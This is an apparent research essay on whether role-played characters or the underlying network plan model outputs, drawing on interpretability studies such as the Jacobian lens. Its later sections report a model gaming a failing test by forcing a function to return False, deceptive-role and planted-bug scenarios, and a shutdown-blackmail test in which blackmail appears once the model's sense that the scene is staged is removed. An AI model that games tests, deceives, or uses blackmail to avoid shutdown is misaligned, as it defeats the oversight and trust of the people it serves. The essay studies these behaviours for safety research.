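A text can be in a character's voice while the choices in it come from somewhere else. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *ANIMASK*. They took 40 stories and scripts, stopped each a little after the middle, and had six models play the characters from there. At every important choice, they ran the model again without the character's personality, values and goals, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far.

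A judge model placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by means such as force or deception. It also decided which steps the character's description supported. If I is the set of supported steps, y the character's action and y⁰ the action without the description, the two main measures are

adherence = P(y ∈ I)

efficacy = P(y ∈ I and y⁰ ≠ y).

Adherence is how often the character acts as described. Efficacy is how often it does so because of the description. Across 2,824 choices by characters who had stayed recognisable in interviews, adherence ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, but efficacy only from 0.07 to 0.18. GPT-5.5 scored 0.86 for adherence and 0.17 for efficacy, so in 69% of cases its character acted as described, but the model would have taken an equally forceful action without the description.

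When the character and the model's default differed, the default was more often the cautious one. If the description called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. The character Isolde puts her supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so perfectly in every interview. But at a moment that called for force, she backed down, and so did the model without her description. Across all the characters, how well they described their values in interviews had almost no relation to how much their descriptions changed their choices.

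The same caution affected whole stories. Most of the continuations stalled, and only 7 of the 240 ended with a goal achieved. The human writers resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories.

Efficacy understates the character's influence, because the story so far includes choices the character made when it had its full description. The scale is also coarse, so two quite different actions can count as the same. Still, Isolde's case is a reason not to rely on voice. If she had written "I'll wait until morning" before she backed down, the plan would have sounded like hers, but her values would not have explained it.

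The caution isn't necessarily the network's. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing the description reveals the habits of a post-trained model, which are largely the Assistant's. Isolde may be cautious because the Assistant is playing her, much as a gentle actor may play a tyrant mildly. A plan in her voice would then reflect both characters, but the proposal doesn't account for the Assistant. Running the same test on base models would help show whether the caution comes from post-training.

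### How to test for voice

Zhang and colleagues coded characters' actions but not their reasoning. An obvious next step is to have Isolde reason in writing before she acts. If her written reason for holding back is that she would lose an ally by making a threat, the caution has become part of her own plan, but if the reason is that the scene shouldn't become too violent, someone else is planning for her.

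Readers could also judge voice without knowing which model wrote the text. Researchers would remove company names and other clues, mix in real monologues and authors' notes, and ask them whether each passage is by the character or about it. Because the source of the monologues and notes is known, the answers on those passages would show how often readers are wrong. Questions about values would be more useful than maths problems, for the reason given above.

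Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in models' hidden states that separates a model's usual Assistant persona from other characters. Researchers could also measure how active this direction is in the reasoning, in the answer, and in passages where the model writes about an assistant in the third person. Without the third-person passages for comparison, a high score might mean only that the text is about the Assistant.

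Researchers could test whether the voice matters by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and answers, one with reasoning in the Assistant's voice and one with reasoning written as an author's notes. If the first copy kept its character better under pressure and in unfamiliar situations, that would support the argument for a shared voice. Just asking a model to reason in a different voice may not work, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models are poor at controlling their reasoning text.

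The most direct test is still whether the character's ignorance limits the reasoning. Suppose Linda wrongly believes that David wrote her a glowing reference, and a model has to reason before writing her next line. "David has been so kind, I should take him to lunch" is Linda's plan. "Linda doesn't know what the letter really says yet, so she should invite him to lunch" is a plan made for Linda by someone who knows more than she does, though it leads to the same invitation. If a model's reasoning regularly took the second form, its written plans would not be the character's, even if its answers sounded like her.

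## Traces of the character in hidden computation

Linda's mistake about the letter could also affect what the network computes before it writes her next line, which would be evidence against the claim that hidden planning belongs only to the network. Looking for such effects requires identifying which hidden states a character could put into words, and researchers at Anthropic published a method for doing this in July 2026.

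### A lens for words the model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for hidden states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number coming out of a calculation changes when each number going in changes slightly. For every layer l, they computed an average Jacobian:

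Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here hₗ,t is the hidden state at layer l and position t, and h_final,t′ is the hidden state after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions in 1,000 texts similar to those in pre-training.

To read a hidden state h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ h)),

where W is the matrix with which the network turns its last hidden state into a score for each token, norm is the network's usual rescaling, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. In effect, the lens skips the remaining layers and substitutes their average effect. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

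Averaging a hidden state's effects across texts separates words the model could say from words it is about to say. A hidden state that represents a spider makes the model more likely to say "8" in a question about legs, and other words in other texts. Most of these effects cancel out in the average, which leaves a general tendency to say "spider" if the occasion arises.

The lens gives every token its own direction in the hidden states. Typically, only about 25 of these directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the hidden states that such small combinations can produce. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they studied most, the lens returns mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the next token in the last few. In the layers between, it often returns words that appear in neither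 the prompt nor the reply. In one test, the model was instructed to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven".

Researchers can also exchange one word for another. If V holds the directions for two words and c = V⁺h says how much of each is in the hidden state (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), the new hidden state is

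h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two amounts. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else in it would stay the same.

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's own models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the invited commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

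### Hidden choices the Assistant can report

The proposal predicts that the Assistant can't report a hidden plan except by guessing from the text. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on this prediction. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped the hidden "Soccer" for "Rugby" and left the text unchanged, the model said "Rugby". An outsider guessing from the text would have had no reason to change the answer.

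They then checked whether the J-space mattered more than other hidden states that represented the same thing. They built a representation of each item without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the inside part held only 6% to 7% of the variation.

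In another experiment, researchers told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in its hidden states and asked it to name the thought. While the model read the question, they added the direction for "lightning" to those states. The model named lightning at the right point in its reply and not before. The method worked for most of the words they tried.

These results also bear on Shanahan and colleagues' argument that a chatbot playing twenty questions never settles on an object. In seven prompts, a user asked the model to think of something and not reveal it yet. The item it eventually named was usually at or near the top of the lens while the model was still reading the request. This was typically not true of the base model. A recent chatbot may therefore settle on an object before naming it. But seven prompts is a small sample, and a model that always favours soccer would show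 "soccer" early even if it made its choice late.

### From spider to ant

A model might be able to report a hidden word without using it to reason. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". When they replaced the hidden "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6".

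Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at lower layers than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". This makes it less likely that the swap worked because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8".

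The lens also showed a planned rhyme, like the one Lindsey and colleagues had found in the carrot couplet with a different method. After "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". Because the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, "fight" meets the strict definition of a plan.

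Gurnee and colleagues split the intermediate concepts into two parts, as they had done with the reports, and tested each part on 90 questions. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the other part did so in 28%. Some of these cases might have been due to higher layers detecting the new concept and putting it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space values fixed, the figure fell to 6%.

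An arithmetic example shows that later computation uses these values. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Changing the hidden 21 to 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, and changing the hidden 42 to 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely. The lens also showed "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" changed the answer to 70.

In a test of facts about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps changed the answer as expected in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. Nearly all the swaps between countries succeeded, but none between number words did at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space in such tasks, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses.

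### What runs without the J-space

Much of what a model does doesn't seem to need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked, the model then said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when somebody had inserted a French sentence. The word "Spanish" was in the lens during all these tasks, but the model used it for only some of them.

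In another set of passages, all the lines were about the same length. The model continued them and broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. No numbers appeared in the lens, and changing any hidden count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same change turned the answer "46" into "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S".

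They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

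On the school word problems of GSM8K, removing the J-space did much less damage when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think the model can write down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, a written step and a verbalizable hidden step can do the same job, which makes it odd to attribute one to the character and the other to the network, as the proposal does.

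### Moving the line inside the forward pass

A defender could redraw the line so that computation the model could put into words belongs to the character, whether or not the model writes it down, and automatic computation belongs to the network. Planning a rhyme would then belong to the poet, while tracking a line's length to decide where it breaks would belong to the network.

This version has two advantages. A search would still belong to the Assistant after training removed the written steps, provided that the hidden steps went through the J-space. The version also explains why the Assistant can report some hidden plans and not others. In the sum above, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space even though the result, 21, appears there. Under the revised line, the 21 would belong to the Assistant, and the method of addition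 would belong to the network.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that models may have this limitation in general. They compare models to people, who often have false ideas about how they reached a conclusion. They cite an earlier finding that a model's account of how it adds has little to do with how it actually adds.

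Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired Gurnee and colleagues. In this theory, specialised processes in the brain work separately until a piece of information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. Dehaene and Naccache distinguish this general availability from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself and includes it in its reasoning. In their view, the base model has general availability but doesn't seem to have self-monitoring, and post-training adds the Assistant's perspective. General availability would let the whole network use a plan without making the plan anybody's, so the revised line would work only if the J-space also contained somebody's point of view.

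### The Assistant's reactions during the user's turn

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a point of view by comparing Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. In one prompt, a user mentions taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens showed "safe" and "safely" in the post-trained model for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both.

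The user in this example is pleased and hasn't noticed any danger. The warning is what the Assistant would think, but it appears during the user's turn. The same pattern appeared in ten prompts about other hazards and nine in which the user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical. Both models then wrote similar replies, with similar words in the lens. The main difference was that the post-trained model had often represented "sorry" or "grief" before the Assistant's turn began.

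According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research, the base model's J-space seems to model the user during the user's message. That would also be a trace of a character in hidden computation, though the character is the user rather than the Assistant. The base model's J-space might represent whoever is speaking, while post-training gives the Assistant a lasting place in it.

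Post-training plausibly explains this bias towards the Assistant. It adjusts the network on the Assistant's lines but not the user's, so the network is under less pressure to predict what the user will say next and can use those positions to prepare a reply. The extent of the bias probably varies between models. In informal trials, Qwen 3 32B could still continue a user's message in the user's style, but Gemma 4 31B tended to repeat one word endlessly or switch to the Assistant's voice.

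The Assistant also seems to leave traces when the model plays somebody else. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a demon, a poet and a parent. At the start of its turns, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the lens. They didn't when the model played Claude as usual, and they never did in the base model on the same transcripts. The same words appeared in conversations where another model's text had made the Assistant drift out of character. This fits the suspicion, raised by Isolde's caution, that the Assistant is still present while the model plays a role.

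In a third comparison, the researchers asked the model to choose between options with no agreed answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then made its reply begin with the option it had not preferred. Right after those words, "BUT" was prominent in the lens, much more so than in the base model or after a forced factual error. Yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the option it had been given. Here the hidden state reflected the Assistant's preference more faithfully than the text did, the reverse of what we would expect from the proposal. However, the researchers had chosen the opening words, so the argument that followed was hardly the Assistant's free choice.

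The model even seems to register when it fails to control its thoughts. When Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden word nearly always appeared in the lens. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. They consider this their most speculative sign of self-monitoring, since the instruction alone might produce "damn" whether or not the model fails.

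### Practising principles it doesn't state

If silent reasoning uses representations of what a model could say, then changing what it would say if asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, let the model begin each one and stopped it at a random turn.
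2. They added a question asking it to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do would be.
3. They had the model write a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model on the reflection alone, given the task and the question.

In one example, the model silenced a failing software test by making a form's save function always return "False", and the reflection called this deceptive. The training never rewarded the model for behaving differently in the task itself.

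The researchers then measured the model's behaviour without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. In 100 shorter scenarios, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win bigger fees. Another model graded the replies from 0 (openly disclosing the deception) to 1 (carrying it through). The researchers also repeated both tests after removing the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active during training.

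| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, removing the words undid almost all of the trained model's improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, which is good evidence that the training worked through concepts the model could have put into words. The second test is less clear, because removing the words made the untrained model worse too and the trained model kept a good part of its improvement. The training must therefore also have worked in other ways.

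The result counts against the claim that hidden computation belongs only to the network. The researchers trained the Assistant to express certain values, and those values then shaped decisions it wrote nothing about. Even if the network had learned a rule about honest text, the Assistant's values predicted where the rule would apply. By Dennett's test, which Keeling and Street used, that is a reason to attribute the values to the Assistant.

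### Traits and a biased coin

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found a character's traits more directly in hidden states, as Marks and colleagues recount. They identified directions, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to the hidden states produces the corresponding behaviour. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training can all make a vector more or less active, so a character described in the prompt and one shaped by training seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms.

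These vectors consist of concepts that the network learned in pre-training. The vector for "evil", for example, breaks down into more specific concepts such as insults and psychological manipulation. The direction that Lu and colleagues found for the Assistant also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. So hidden states vary with the character, as we would expect if the look-ahead follows the character's aims, although a vector for flattery represents a trait rather than a plan.

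An experiment by Marks and colleagues gets closer to planning. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin, and cut it off just before the result. The Assistant must calculate the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with other tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred. The base model gave heads and tails about equal probability.

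No written reasoning came before the coin's result, and it wasn't the Assistant's turn to speak. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations, which follow from different views of the network:

- On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on preferences of its own that mirror the Assistant's.
- On a view that treats the conversation as a story, the network has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.
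- On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, including other characters' lines.

Only the first explanation attributes an aim to the network itself, and that aim is a copy of the Assistant's. The third is harder to apply to the coin, because a user who prefers heads can't make a coin land heads and would have to misreport the result.

The poisoning example, at least, may have a simpler explanation. Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a recipe for anthrax with no dialogue around it. A general habit of steering away from harmful text could also favour "heads", without any representation of the task to come. To show that the model was planning, researchers would have to find such a representation just before the coin's result and show that changing it changed the result.

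### Objections to the revised line

The J-space exists in base models, which have no Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction is enough to produce it, and that the base model's J-space doesn't favour any one point of view. If general availability were enough to make a computation a character's, every base model would contain characters' thoughts, even when continuing a train timetable, which has no characters. A defender of this view could accept it only for stories, where the thoughts could belong to David and Linda, but then the J-space would no longer determine whose thoughts they are.

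A concept the model could put into words isn't necessarily an intention. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. By the start of its turn, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Those words might have reflected a temptation, a reading of the plot or an expectation of what an AI in such a story would do. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". With these and similar words removed, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its recognition that the scene was staged had some influence on its behavior.

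Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the contents of the J-space are only weakly tied to the Assistant's perspective. Removing part of the J-space made the model's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, and had the same effect on the model's descriptions of a person opening an unexpected letter.

The other half of the revised line also has a problem, because automatic computation can still belong to the character. A Spanish narrator's fluent Spanish is surely the narrator's own, but it continues even when "Spanish" disappears from the J-space. Practice may also move a computation from one side of the line to the other. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space altogether. Under the revised line, the Assistant's most ingrained faults would then not count as its own.

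Role-play makes a character's thoughts harder to identify. When the Assistant plays a demon, the J-space contains "fictional", which is probably not the demon's thought, but it may also contain the demon's next threat. A single line between verbalizable and automatic computation can't separate the two. The test with Linda's false belief about Dallas might not settle this either, because the J-space could contain both "Oklahoma" and "Texas", perhaps alongside "fictional".

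The lens might not be able to show which character has which thought in such a case, because it gives a list of separate tokens with nothing to connect them. If David knows the letter is lukewarm and Linda thinks it is glowing, "lukewarm" and "glowing" could both appear without any sign of who believes which. The lens can miss even common words if the vocabulary splits them into several tokens, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black".

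Gurnee and colleagues have tried two ways around this. The first averages the hidden states that come just before a given word, which works for longer words and names. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" this way changed the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German. The second trains another model to describe hidden states in short phrases. When Haiku 4.5 read the email announcing the shutdown, one of these phrases was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". This is much closer to someone's thought than a list of words is, and it sounds like the Assistant's. But the describing model chose the phrase, and it could have added the "my" itself.
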